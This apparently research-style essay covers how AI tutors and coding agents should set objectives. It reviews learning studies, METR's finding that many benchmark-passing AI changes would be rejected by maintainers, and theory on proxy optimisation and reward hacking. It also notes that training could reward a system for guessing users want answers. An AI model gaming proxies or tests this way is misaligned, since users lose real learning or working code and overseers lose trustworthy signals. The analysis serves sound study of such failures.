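| Use of the assistant | People | Minutes | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
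| Started with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it check and fix code repeatedly | 4 | 31 | 24% |

The twelve people in the first three rows averaged about 69 per cent, roughly the same as people with no assistant. The groups are tiny, and the programmers chose their own way of working, so those who asked questions may already have been more curious or more able.

People in both the first and fourth rows used code the assistant had written. Their finished programs could look identical, and only the conversation would show who had tried to understand the code. Counting messages would not help either, since the people who kept returning for fixes asked a lot and scored lowest.

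A small pilot for the study suggests that some help is harmless. The assistant saved people a significant amount of time, but those without it had often got stuck on Python syntax that had nothing to do with Trio. In the main study, everyone received syntax hints. Similarly, the fractions tutor could read word problems aloud, which would spare a weak reader some effort without doing any of the mathematics for her.

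### When AI help improves learning

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, got a more encouraging result from 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States. The students had up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as carbon capture, and write an essay on it. A random subset could use AI tools. On a test immediately afterwards that didn't allow AI, these students scored 6.7 percentage points higher than the others, or 0.27 standard deviations. A week later they were still 5.1 points ahead. Some students in the AI group had broken the rules on the first test, but the researchers estimate that this explains at most a modest share of the gain.

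The essays written with AI were hardly better than those written without it. A week later, everyone wrote a second essay without AI, and the students who had used it for the first one wrote more clearly and kept closer to the question. A teacher who graded only the first essays would have missed most of what AI did for these students, just as someone watching the unfed rats in the maze would have missed what they were learning.

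These results may differ from those in Turkey because the students used AI differently. At Middlebury, the most common use was explaining concepts. Contractor and Reyes used chat logs to separate "augmentation" users, who worked with the AI, from "automation" users, who had it do the work. Augmentation users kept their gains on the test a week later. Automation users had produced better essays with AI but lost that advantage without it. The students again chose how to use AI, so the comparison can't show that changing how someone uses it would change what they learn. But the Turkish pupils were solving set problems whose answers they could copy, which made automation easy.

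### Code that passes its tests

Completion should suit a coding agent's user better than it suits a pupil, because the user usually wants the code itself. This holds only if she would accept the work the agent finishes.

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from 12 open-source software projects. It counts a problem as solved when the agent's change passes automated tests. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares that standard with the judgement of maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers from three of the projects review 296 AI-written changes without telling them where each one came from. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests.

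Maintainers also disagree with one another, so METR mixed in 47 changes that people had written and the projects had already accepted. The maintainers approved only 68 per cent of these. METR divided the AI models' approval rates by 0.68, so that a model with a raw rate of 34 per cent scored 50 per cent. Even after this correction, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than on the automated tests, compared with about 35 points lower without it.

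Some of the rejected changes only broke a project's style conventions. Others damaged unrelated code or didn't fix the reported problem at all, even though they had passed. A user who doesn't care about style would still want to know about those failures.

The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after a review, so METR does not conclude that agents are unable to write acceptable code. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better. An earlier, smaller METR comparison used 18 tasks, one model and METR's own staff as reviewers. Those tasks required changes of more than 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the new study, so the two results do not show a trend.

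Tests can also fail good code. In a July 2026 post on coding benchmarks, OpenAI pointed out that programmers often write tests to check one particular change, and such tests may reject a different solution that works. METR looked for this in a small sample and found it in only one of 27 problems.

How good the code has to be depends on who will use it. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Are LLMs not getting better?* doubts that a large professional project would accept most of the changes he makes with AI. On his one-person project, he accepts all of them automatically and deals with problems later because that is faster.

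### When finishing is the purpose

A woman renewing her passport wants the form filled in correctly but has no interest in understanding it, so an assistant that quizzed her on it would waste her time. Completion is the right objective for her, provided the developer counts the form as finished when the passport office accepts it rather than when every box is filled. A pupil with a page of fractions may type the same request, "help me finish this", but finishing the page is useful to her only if she learns from it.

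The setting partly indicates what a person needs. In a review of research on AI in formal education, Microsoft (2025) notes that industry first looked to language models for productivity, while educators have other priorities, such as critical thinking. But a student may just want her bibliography alphabetized, and a new employee may need to learn the job. Anthropic suggests that AI could speed up work people already know how to do while slowing how quickly they learn new skills. Its earlier finding that AI could cut the time for some tasks by 80 per cent came from research on tasks for which people already had the skills.

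Having an AI complete a task may leave a person worse off if she needs the same skill later, even if she only wants the work done. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) presents a mathematical model of this. In the model, workers choose how much effort to make by weighing its burden against what it adds to their output, and AI help substitutes for some of that effort. Workers gain skill at a rate λ that depends on their effort, and lose it at a constant rate μ.

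With two skill levels, the long-run share of time a worker spends at the higher level is λ/(λ + μ). Suppose that without AI a worker finishes 40 jobs a month at the lower level and 100 at the higher, and that λ is three times μ. She spends three-quarters of her time at the higher level and averages 85 jobs a month. With AI she finishes 60 jobs at the lower level and 110 at the higher, but she makes so little effort that λ falls to a third of μ. She now spends a quarter of her time at the higher level, so her average falls to 72.5 jobs even though AI raises her output at each level.

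These numbers are invented, and a smaller drop in λ would leave the worker with a net gain. In the paper, the worker loses overall when the long-term harm from lost skill outweighs the short-term gain from AI. That harm is close to zero for the woman with the passport form, since she won't see another for years. It is greater for a junior programmer who will have to repair the code next month.

### Asking for the purpose, or guessing it

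The simplest way for a system to learn a user's purpose is to ask. Some products already let people choose a learning mode, such as Study Mode in ChatGPT or the learning mode in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A teacher can also choose for a class.

A pupil's answer may depend on when she is asked what she wants. With homework due the next morning, she will probably ask for the answers, even if she would have chosen to learn fractions at the start of term. Kleinberg and his co-authors' model of impulsive and reflective choice suggests asking early and keeping to her answer, while letting her change it through a step that takes a little thought. Asking also works better for goals than for methods, because a pupil can know that she wants to learn without knowing which help would get in her way. "Students usually don't know what they don't know," said Angel Chung, who built the adaptive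 Python tutor tested in Taipei, in The Hechinger Report's *The quest to build a better AI tutor*.

A system can also infer the user's purpose. A school account, a photograph of a worksheet, or a third question about common denominators in one week would each suggest a learner. When Contractor and Reyes separated their two kinds of user, they found that chat logs were informative too. But a system that took the Turkish pupils' most common message at face value would have concluded that they only wanted answers.

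A human tutor has the advantage of knowing the pupil over time. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) contrasts current AI systems with human mentors, who track a person's progress and put growth ahead of immediate results. A system that considers each request separately can't detect that a pupil has asked for the same help three times.

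The maker is more likely to notice one kind of wrong guess than the other. If the system treats the woman with the passport form as a learner, she will complain or go elsewhere. If it treats a pupil as someone who only wants to finish, the pupil will be pleased, and the damage will appear weeks later in an exam that the maker may never see. A maker who corrects the system's guesses in response to complaints will therefore make it more likely to do the work for everyone.

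Training could add to this bias. If the system guesses the purpose and then earns a reward for serving it, it can earn more by guessing that people want answers, because giving an answer is easier than teaching. Developers should take the purpose from a source the system cannot influence, such as the user's setting, the teacher's choice or human reviewers' reading of a sample of conversations.

Some users have both purposes. The junior programmer's employer wants a feature by Friday, and she needs to understand it well enough to repair it in March. An assistant could write the code and then offer to go through it with her. Two of Shen and Tamkin's participants worked this way unprompted. They took about four and a half minutes longer than those who handed over everything, and they had the highest quiz scores in the study. Two people are too few to prove much, but the extra time was short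 enough to make the idea worth a proper trial.

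## Defining comprehension, transfer and motivation

Once the maker of the fractions tutor knows that a pupil wants to learn, it must still define learning. A usable definition is specific enough that a stranger would know what to ask the pupil, when to ask it and which answers to accept, so that two people who test the same pupil reach the same verdict. Some choices will be arbitrary, such as whether five right answers out of six are enough. The maker should settle them before seeing any results, because afterwards it will be tempted to pick whatever makes the tutor look good.

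### Sustained comprehension

A definition of sustained comprehension has to state the task, the delay and the absence of help. For the fractions tutor, it could read as follows:

> Twelve weeks after her last session on the topic, the pupil works on paper without the tutor, a calculator or notes. She compares three pairs of fractions and adds three other pairs, all with denominators up to twelve and none used in her practice. She then explains to an adult why her method works for one of the sums. She passes if she gets at least five of the six answers right and her explanation mentions the size of the pieces as well as the steps.

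The fractions have to be new because a pupil can memorise that 1/3 + 1/4 makes 7/12. The pupil also has to give an explanation because some pupils, like Benny, make up their own rules, and has to work without help because the Turkish pupils relied too heavily on their chatbot.

The delay before the test should match when the pupil will need what she learned. Twelve weeks fits the aim that pupils still understand fractions next term. During a long delay, though, the teacher goes on teaching, so a pupil may pass even if the tutor didn't help her. The maker therefore needs a randomly chosen comparison group, and it has to follow up pupils who stopped using the tutor or missed the test. If it leaves them out, a tutor that drives away the weakest pupils will appear to have improved the average.

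### How fast memory fades

A maker that doesn't want to wait twelve weeks may try to predict the result from an earlier test. Language apps make predictions of this kind when they decide which words a learner should review. Settles and Meeder (2016), in *A Trainable Spaced Repetition Model for Language Learning*, describe the one that the app Duolingo built. It starts from the forgetting curve of the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus, in which the probability p of recalling an item depends on the time Δ since the learner last practised it and on the half-life h of her memory:

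p = 2^(−Δ/h)

Immediately after practice, Δ is zero and p is 1. When the elapsed time equals the half-life, p is one half, and every further half-life halves it again.

Suppose a pupil learns the rule for common denominators on a Monday, and her memory of it has a half-life of seven days. Her probability of recalling the rule is 2^(−2/7), about 0.82, on Wednesday, 0.5 by the next Monday, and 2^(−4), about 0.06, four weeks after the lesson. If a few well-spaced reviews lengthened the half-life to 28 days, she would have a probability of 0.5 of recalling the rule four weeks after the last review.

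The app estimates the half-life from the learner's record. One simple version follows the Leitner system, a 1972 method for sorting paper flashcards into boxes. Each right answer doubles the half-life and each wrong answer halves it, so a word that starts at one day reaches four days after three right answers and one wrong one.

Settles and Meeder fitted the weights to 12.9 million practice records instead. Their predictions of recall missed by 0.128 on average, compared with 0.235 for the Leitner version. Learners recalled about 86 per cent of words overall, and predicting that average every time missed by 0.175. The fitted model was still poor at telling remembered words from forgotten ones. Given one of each, it rated the remembered word as more likely to be recalled only 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

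Later researchers have mostly moved away from the simple half-life. *Predicting Recall Probability to Adaptively Prioritize Study* (2018), which uses data from the study app Quizlet, points to evidence that a power law describes forgetting better. In a power law, forgetting slows down as time passes. One reason is that memories differ in strength: the fragile ones go early, and those that survive fade slowly. Schill (2026), in *Interpretable Memory Models for Spaced Repetition*, builds a model on this idea. Without the terms for repeated reviews and for an extra slowing with age, its curve is

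p = (1 + t/s)^(−α)

where t is the time since practice, s sets the timescale and α sets the steepness.

The choice of curve matters a great deal to a maker that tests early, because a single early result can fit two curves that predict very different recall later. Suppose 80 per cent of pupils recall the rule one week after the lesson. A half-life curve through that point has a half-life of about 22 days and predicts that 7 per cent will recall the rule after twelve weeks. A power curve through the same point, with s set to one day, predicts 62 per cent.

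More data of the same kind might not help. Schill points out that practice logs contain only the intervals that existing software scheduled, so a model can predict the logs accurately and still be wrong about longer intervals. His own model has seven fitted weights and comes within about 1 per cent of the accuracy of a leading model with 34. He prefers it because each term has a justification, though he has not yet compared the two in a live test with learners. A tutor whose log contains only next-day and next-week reviews has the same gap, and its maker can fill it only by testing at least some pupils after the full twelve weeks.

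### Recall without understanding

Even a perfect forecast of recall would not predict comprehension. A pupil may remember for years that she has to "make the bottoms the same" when adding fractions without knowing why. One way to check is to ask her to say, without calculating, whether 3/7 + 2/5 is more or less than 1. If she understands fractions, she can see that the answer is less than 1 because both are less than a half, whereas if she knows only the rule, she has to work out the sum.

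Conversely, a pupil who has forgotten the rule may draw two bars, cut them into equal pieces and work the rule out again. She would fail a recall test even though she understands more than the pupil who passed it.

Practising recall is one of the best-supported ways to make knowledge last. *From Answer Generators to Reasoning Facilitators* (2026) summarises this research and adds, from work by Pan and Rickard, that the benefit carries over to new tasks only when they require the same relation or principle. The maker of an AI tutor can therefore use a forgetting model to schedule pupils' reviews, but should not count predicted recall as comprehension in the objective, because the tutor could raise predicted recall by drilling answers.

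### How far knowledge has to travel

Researchers have disagreed for a century about how often people transfer what they learn. Detterman (1993) argued that they rarely do, though he admitted that this seems strange when so many inventions apply old principles to new situations. Others think transfer is everywhere if you know where to look. Part of the disagreement comes from loose definitions. Dinsmore et al. (2014) cite a review of transfer studies from 2003 to 2009 that found many never defined the term, so a success in one study may not be equivalent to one in another.

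Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, proposed nine dimensions on which a new task can differ from the original lesson. Learned skill, performance change and memory demands concern what the learner carries over. The other six concern the context. The examples here apply them to the fractions tutor:

| Dimension | Small step from the lesson | Large step from the lesson |
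|---|---|---|
| Learned skill | The steps for adding 1/3 and 1/4 | The principle that only pieces of equal size can be counted together |
| Performance change | Faster or more accurate answers | A better way of approaching a problem |
| Memory demands | The question names the method | The pupil has to notice that fractions apply |
| Knowledge domain | Other sums with fractions | Cooking or map reading |
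| Physical context | The same classroom | A kitchen at home |
| Temporal context | The same lesson | The next school year |
| Functional context | Another exercise for school | A meal that people will eat |
| Social context | Alone, as in practice | With her family |
| Modality | A typed answer, as in practice | Flour in a measuring cup |

A task can be far from the lesson on one dimension and close on another. If the tutor's maker asks pupils to adapt a recipe for four to feed six, on a worksheet headed "Fractions" the morning after the lesson, only the knowledge domain has changed much. Because of the heading, pupils also don't have to notice that the problem calls for fractions, which is the hardest part of the real task. Because tasks vary in so many ways, Barnett and Ceci think it is misguided to estimate one overall effect size for far transfer. A maker that claims transfer should say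 which of the nine dimensions it changed, and by how much.

In 1999, Bransford and Schwartz observed that in the usual transfer test, people must solve a new problem straight away, without books, colleagues or second attempts. In life, people can usually learn something about a new problem before they have to solve it. They therefore suggested measuring preparation for future learning, meaning how well earlier lessons help a person learn the next thing. Many schools say they want something close to this. *Efficiency and Innovation in Transfer* describes school superintendents who hoped that pupils would keep learning for themselves after they left school.

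For the fractions tutor, such a test could use percentages. Pupils who had used the tutor and pupils who had used a textbook would read the same page on percentages, with one worked example, and then answer questions about it. If the tutor's pupils learned more from the page, their earlier lessons had prepared them better, even if the two groups had done equally badly on percentages before reading it. The page helps the pupils, but everyone gets the same page, and it doesn't answer the questions for them.

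This test takes longer than an ordinary one, and a pupil's score also depends on how well she reads. The maker therefore has to assign pupils to the tutor or the textbook at random, and small groups may still differ in reading ability. But the test can detect a benefit that an ordinary test would miss, particularly in the first minutes of a new topic, when what pupils already know can mislead them. For example, a pupil who knows that 8 is more than 4 may at first conclude that 1/8 is more than 1/4.

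### Transfer in the Eedi trial

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team, Google and Eedi, 2025) describes a British trial that measured transfer alongside immediate success. The trial covered 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five secondary schools that already used Eedi, a mathematics platform, in class. LearnLM is an AI model that Google had adapted for teaching.

Pupils worked through short units of multiple-choice questions, each unit on one topic. When a pupil got the first question wrong, the platform gave her help and asked the question again. The researchers randomly assigned 91 pupils to receive written hints that matched their wrong answers, and 74 to receive tutoring by chat. Each time one of those 74 needed help, the platform randomly assigned her either a human tutor working alone or LearnLM supervised by a human tutor. The supervising tutor read every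 message before it went out and could edit or replace it. The tutors sent about three-quarters of LearnLM's messages unchanged.

| Measure | Written hint | Human tutor | Supervised LearnLM | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, second attempt | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% | 33.3% |
| Any question in the unit after the help | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% | 66.7% |
| First question on the next topic | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% | 25.0% |

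Human tutors beat written hints by 26 percentage points on the second attempt, but by fewer than five on the next topic. Judging the tutoring by second attempts alone would greatly overestimate how much of the benefit carried over.

The comparison that drew most attention is supervised LearnLM's 5.5-point lead over human tutors on the next topic. The LearnLM Team reports 95 per cent credible intervals, which have a 95 per cent probability of containing the true value if the assumptions of the analysis hold. The interval is 61.1 to 71.2 per cent for LearnLM and 55.8 to 65.4 per cent for human tutors. For the difference, it is −1.4 to +12.4 points, so the data are compatible with anything from a slight disadvantage to a large advantage for LearnLM. The team estimates a 93.6 per cent probability that LearnLM's sessions were better, which is encouraging for a first trial but leaves the question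 open. A qualified teacher also checked every message from the AI tutor, so the result doesn't show how LearnLM would do alone.

By Barnett and Ceci's dimensions, the next topic tested near transfer, because it built directly on the previous one and appeared on the same platform in the same multiple-choice format. The trial also measured transfer with a single question, which a pupil had a one-in-four chance of guessing correctly. The paper describes the pupils' understanding as more durable, but the trial had no delayed test. The team acknowledges that the design measured immediate outcomes, and recommends that future trials give each pupil one kind of help throughout and follow pupils for several months with outside exams.

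The study may also have understated LearnLM's advantage because the same tutors worked with and without the model. Some told the researchers that they had picked up new ways of questioning from it. If they used these in sessions without the model, the two kinds of tutoring became more alike.

### Reasons for making an effort

Pupils can do the same half hour of practice for very different reasons. Self-determination theory, developed by the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, sorts these reasons by how far a person feels they are her own. A pupil may work on fractions because she finds them interesting. She may find them dull but want to become a nurse and know that nurses calculate doses, so the goal is still her own. Or she may work under pressure, to win a badge, avoid a telling-off or stop feeling guilty.

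A pupil may also use the tutor out of habit, opening it at seven every evening because her tablet chimes, perhaps with no particular reason. While the badges and the chime continue, her log looks the same as those of pupils who use the tutor for other reasons. The differences appear when the badges and the chime stop, so a good measure of motivation has to look at what pupils do without them.

A questionnaire is the cheapest measure of motivation. Unlike a log, it lets pupils report their reasons directly, by responding to statements such as "I do this because I enjoy it" and "I do this because I would get into trouble otherwise". Pupils are better placed to report what they enjoy than how much they have learned. But they may give the answer they think the teacher wants, and a questionnaire given straight after a fun session measures their mood at that moment.

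Free-choice behaviour is harder to exaggerate than self-reported motivation. For example, a teacher ends a fractions lesson ten minutes early and tells the class that they can read, draw, do a puzzle or carry on with fractions, and that nobody will check. The measure is the share of pupils who carry on with fractions. There have to be decent alternatives and no points on offer, because otherwise the choice may reflect boredom or the value of the points. A pupil may still choose fractions out of worry about a coming test, so the system's maker should also ask some pupils why they made their choice.

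Persistence after failure measures motivation when it matters most. The maker gives a pupil a problem she will probably get wrong and records whether she makes another serious attempt. This is closer to the definition of motivation than a count of minutes, but more persistence is not always better. A pupil who tries the same wrong method six times would be better off asking for help. The measure should therefore count a request for an explanation as persistence, but not random guesses.

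Tutoring for comprehension can undermine motivation. In the Eedi trial, 44 per cent of the tutors' edits to LearnLM's messages changed the pace to avoid exasperating the pupil. The model kept asking pupils to explain their reasoning after they had found the answer and wanted to move on. These questions may have helped understanding, but the tutors judged that a frustrated pupil would stop listening.

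### How rewards weaken interest

Offering points and badges to raise low motivation can backfire. In 1973, Lepper, Greene and Nisbett published an experiment with nursery-school children who already liked drawing with felt-tip pens. They promised some of the children a certificate for drawing, surprised others with the same certificate afterwards and gave the rest nothing. A week or two later, they put the pens out among other toys with no certificate on offer. The children who had been promised a certificate spent about half as much time drawing as those in the other two groups.

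One explanation is that these children came to see drawing as something they did for a certificate, so they had less reason to draw without one. According to self-determination theory, a promised reward can also feel like control, which reduces the sense of acting by choice. The surprise certificate did not have this effect, so the promise seems to matter more than the certificate itself. Psychologists still dispute how common the effect is in ordinary classrooms, and a badge may be a sensible way to get a pupil started on fractions if she has no interest in them to lose. To check how the badges affect motivation, the maker can withdraw them for a few weeks and see who carries on.

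Duolingo showed a strength meter for each skill, which turned gold when the app predicted that the learner remembered the skill well. According to Settles and Meeder, many learners said they practised "just to keep the tree gold" when they could have been learning something new.

The company tested its new memory model on just under a million learners, and the share who came back to practise the next day fell by 7.3 per cent. Settles and Meeder took this, together with favourable comments, as a good sign. A later experiment, with 3.3 million learners, removed the model's separate weights for individual words. The share returning to practise rose by 9.5 per cent, and the share returning for any activity rose by 12 per cent. They took this as a good sign too. Both readings may be right, since learners could have dropped pointless practice in the first case and returned to useful practice in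 the second. But if a fall and a rise in the same measure can both be good news, a company can't judge from that measure alone whether learners are better motivated, and neither experiment measured how much anyone had learned.

### Learning and motivation in the Harvard trial

In a trial at Harvard in autumn 2023, Gregory Kestin, Kelly Miller and colleagues tested what 194 introductory physics students learned and asked them about their motivation, as the university reported in *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024). One week, half the students worked on problems in class with guidance from an instructor, while the others took a parallel lesson at home with an AI tutor. The next week they swapped, so the researchers could compare each student's results from both kinds of lesson. The tutor had the correct solutions in its instructions and revealed only one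 step at a time.

On the test after the lesson, students averaged 4.4 with the AI tutor and 3.6 in class. The university's headline figure, that learning gains about doubled, refers to improvement over a test before the lesson. If the gain exactly doubled, the average before the lesson would have been 2.8, and students would have improved by 1.6 points with the tutor and 0.8 in class. These figures are preliminary, and Kestin and colleagues have since published the study in *Scientific Reports*.

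Students also said they felt more engaged and motivated with the AI tutor. The trial did not test whether they would have used it by choice. According to The Hechinger Report, the sessions at home took place at a set time, with someone supervising over Zoom. In the literacy trials, by contrast, many children never used the platform. The Harvard students had also tried the tutor for only one lesson, and the lecturer who built it taught their course, so novelty and politeness may have raised their ratings.

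The trial compared two complete ways of learning, so it can't show which difference between them affected the results. The students with the AI tutor worked at their own pace and got individual feedback, and the researchers think both helped. The tests came at the end of each lesson, so they didn't measure how much either group remembered a month later.

Higher engagement does not always come with more learning. In a 2024 study, *Ruffle&Riley*, a tutoring system in which two AI characters work through a script with the learner, increased engagement but showed no significant short-term advantage over reading. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) discusses it alongside the Harvard trial as a reason not to expect a simple answer to its title question.

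### A ladder of evidence

Adak and colleagues reviewed 88 studies of tutors based on large language models and sorted them by the strongest claim about learners that each study could support:

| Level | Strongest evidence in the study | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The quality of a component or a single response | 12 |
| 2 | The quality of the teaching, as people or automated judges rate it | 49 |
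| 3 | What happens next in the task or the conversation | 17 |
| 4 | Learning gains that researchers measured in real learners | 9 |
| 5 | Transfer or delayed retention | 1 |

Only ten of the 88 studies measured human learning, and only one of those measured transfer or delayed retention. Many of the others had different aims, such as building better simulated students, and did not set out to measure learning. But of the 34 studies that reported some outcome for the learner or the task, 24 did not measure learning. The levels rank what a study claims, not how well it was done, so a careful study of teaching quality can be more trustworthy than a sloppy study of learning gains.

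The ladder helps show how much a result is worth. In the Turkish trial, practice scores with the chatbot belong on level 3 and the exam without it on level 4. On the Eedi platform, a right answer on the second attempt is also level 3. The first question on the next topic tests a modest form of transfer, but because it followed without a delay and was so close to the original material, a strict reader might leave it on level 4. The Harvard test also belongs on level 4.

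The maker of the fractions tutor needs to split the top level, where Adak and colleagues count either transfer or delayed retention. A pupil might remember how to add fractions for a year but never think of using them in a kitchen, or adapt a recipe an hour after the lesson but forget how by the summer. The levels cover learning but not motivation. A tutor could bring pupils to the top level and leave them unwilling to study fractions again, so the maker has to measure motivation separately.

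### Definitions for the fractions tutor

The maker can now write down what it will look for and when. It should also write down the easiest way to fake each result, since Goodhart's law applies to these measures too. Pupils take every learning test in the table below without the tutor. The delays are starting points that teachers could change.

| Outcome | Observable | Time of measurement | Easiest way to fake it |
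|---|---|---|---|
| Sustained comprehension | Five of six new comparisons and sums right, with an explanation that mentions the size of the pieces | Twelve weeks after the last session | Drill the test questions and a stock explanation shortly before the test |
| Near transfer | Right answers to types of fraction problem that the pupil has not practised | Two weeks after the last session | Slip those types of problem into practice |
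| Far transfer | A recipe for four correctly changed to feed six, in a cookery lesson where nobody mentions fractions | The following term | Teach that recipe, or hint that fractions will help |
| Preparation for future learning | Questions answered correctly after reading one page on percentages | The following term, before the class studies percentages | Teach percentages in advance |
| Motivation: interest | Fractions chosen over other activities in ten free minutes, without points or reminders | Four weeks after any rewards stop | Make the alternatives dull, or let pupils think that someone is checking |
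| Motivation: persistence | Another serious attempt, or a request for an explanation, after a wrong answer | During normal use, and again in a session without the tutor | Count every click as an attempt, or make the first problem barely hard |
| Motivation: reasons | Answers to an anonymous questionnaire about why the pupil practises | Once a term, on a day without a tutor session | Ask straight after the tutor has praised the pupil |

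## Why an incomplete set of measures fails when it is optimised

The maker of the fractions tutor now has seven outcomes to look for, but it can't easily train the tutor on all of them. The software can score a practice problem immediately, but the maker can't check the recipe until a cookery lesson next term. If it optimises only the outcomes it can measure now, the others may get worse. Economists and computer scientists have worked out mathematically when they do. Their models leave out most of what happens in a classroom, so the assumptions matter as much as the conclusions.

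### Paying teachers by test scores

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) discusses an American dispute about paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents thought a fixed salary would be better because they expected teachers paid by test scores to neglect curiosity, creative thinking, and speaking and writing skills, which the tests did not cover. Economic models at the time usually gave a worker only one task, which favoured the supporters' view, but Holmström and Milgrom gave the worker several.

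In their model, a teacher divides her effort between basic skills, which a test measures, and higher-order thinking, which nothing measures. She earns a salary plus a bonus α for each unit of measured work. Three quantities determine how large the bonus should be:

- B₁ is the value to the school of a little more work on basic skills.
- B₂ is the value of a little more work on thinking.
- d is the amount of work on thinking that each extra unit of work on basic skills displaces.

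If the test measures her work on basic skills without error, the best bonus is

α = B₁ − dB₂

Suppose that B₁ and B₂ are both 1, and that each extra hour on basic skills displaces half an hour on thinking. The best bonus is then 0.5, half of what it would be if basic skills were her only task. If work on thinking is worth twice as much, the best bonus is zero, and if it is worth more than that, the school would do better to discourage high scores. When the test is imprecise and teachers dislike uncertain pay, a positive bonus should be even smaller. If teaching basic skills made it easier to teach thinking, d would be negative and the bonus should be more than B₁.

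Holmström and Milgrom give the example of a builder renovating a house. The owner can measure whether he finishes on time, but not his courtesy or attention to detail. If he can shift effort freely between speed and care, any bonus for speed leads him to put all his effort into speed. When the job is worthless without care, the best contract has no bonus, even if the builder doesn't mind uncertain pay.

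A fixed wage works in this model because people enjoy working up to a point, and until then they will divide their time as the employer asks, even without a bonus. The closest equivalent in an AI tutor is what the language model learned from human writing before any reward training, including how to explain fractions. Light training on test scores may leave much of that intact, while heavy training may replace it with whatever raises the scores. A system that learned only from its reward would have no such earlier knowledge, so a weak reward would leave it teaching poorly.

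Holmström and Milgrom show that employers can also benefit from giving the measurable tasks to one worker, with strong incentives, and the rest to another. The tutor's maker could similarly use test scores to train only the part that selects exercises, and not the part that talks to pupils. Exercises could still crowd out conversation, so the maker would also have to reserve time for it. Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), describes how his work moved from pay for performance towards these broader ways of designing a job.

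*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) connects the economics of incomplete contracts with AI. A contract between people almost never covers every circumstance, and neither does an AI system's objective. People can fill the gaps in a contract by drawing on wider structures such as law and custom. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose research on building AI that can do the same, since an AI system otherwise has only its written objective to guide it.

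### Sixty minutes of fractions

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes an agent that, unlike the teacher in the incentive model, has no motivation of its own. A person cares about several features of the world but can include only some of them in the agent's objective. More of each feature is always better, but resources are limited, so at some point more of one means less of another. The agent raises its objective as far as the limit allows.

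"Consequences of Misaligned AI" (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) proves that if an agent settles on a final state, every feature omitted from its objective ends up at its lowest possible level. If any of an omitted feature were left, the agent could give up a little of it and spend the freed resources on a feature in its objective, so it would not have settled.

The same thing can happen in a sixty-minute fractions lesson. The tutor divides the time among hinted practice, unaided problems and problems in new contexts. Suppose the true value of the lesson is the sum of the square roots of the minutes spent on each, so that every activity helps but each additional minute of it helps a little less:

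| What the objective rewards | Hinted practice | Unaided problems | New contexts | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three activities | 20 min | 20 min | 20 min | 13.4 |
| Hinted practice and unaided problems | 30 min | 30 min | 0 min | 11.0 |
| Hinted practice only | 60 min | 0 min | 0 min | 7.7 |

Adding unaided problems to the objective recovers more than half of the value lost by rewarding only hinted practice. But new contexts still get no time, so adding measures doesn't protect an outcome that none of them covers.

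These are the end points, and the lesson can improve on the way to them. Suppose it starts with only four minutes of hinted practice. The maker rewards that activity alone, and the tutor takes the extra minutes equally from the other two. The last column replaces the square roots with natural logarithms:

| Hinted practice | Each other activity | Value with square roots | Value with logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
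| 4 min | 28 min | 12.6 | 8.1 |
| 20 min | 20 min | 13.4 | 9.0 |
| 40 min | 10 min | 12.6 | 8.3 |
| 52 min | 4 min | 11.2 | 6.7 |
| 58 min | 1 min | 9.6 | 4.1 |
| 60 min | 0 min | 7.7 | No lower limit |

By the time hinted practice has grown tenfold, to forty minutes, the lesson is worth about as much as it was at the start, but a maker who measures only hinted practice would think it had kept improving.

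With logarithms, the loss has no limit, because the value of an activity falls towards minus infinity as its minutes approach zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives the conditions for such a loss. Roughly, any change must become either impossible or undesirable if the agent takes it far enough, and at least one omitted feature must be able to fall low enough to outweigh every gain. The square-root lesson does not meet the second condition, because no activity can get less than zero minutes, and cutting one to zero loses only a limited amount of value. Ordinary lessons are probably closer to the square-root case. For instance, the harm to the Turkish pupils who practised with GPT Base was serious but limited.

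Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also simulated a recommender system whose designer cared about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, varied content and the community's well-being. Each objective they tested included only two of the four. For every pair, the total value eventually fell below its starting level.

The most important assumption to check is that the outcomes compete. If unaided problems also prepare pupils for new contexts, rewarding one will raise the other, just as a negative d favours a larger bonus for the teacher. The maker can test this by giving some randomly chosen classes more hinted practice and measuring the other outcomes. If an outcome falls, the maker needs to add it to the objective or set a limit that protects it. If it rises, it is safer to leave out, but only while the tutor keeps raising scores by the same means. Even a complete list of outcomes can fail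 if the rule for combining them is wrong.

### When an incomplete objective is safe

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked whether any proxy is safe however hard a system optimises it. They call a proxy "hackable" if switching from one policy (a rule for choosing actions) to another can raise the proxy while lowering the true objective, and "unhackable" if no switch can do this.

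Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. Suppose the owner rewards it only for the attic. The robot then scores higher by cleaning the attic alone than by cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer the two clean rooms. If she rewards it for both the attic and the bedroom, a higher score never leaves her worse off. The robot can raise its score only by cleaning at least one more rewarded room, which makes up for leaving the kitchen dirty.

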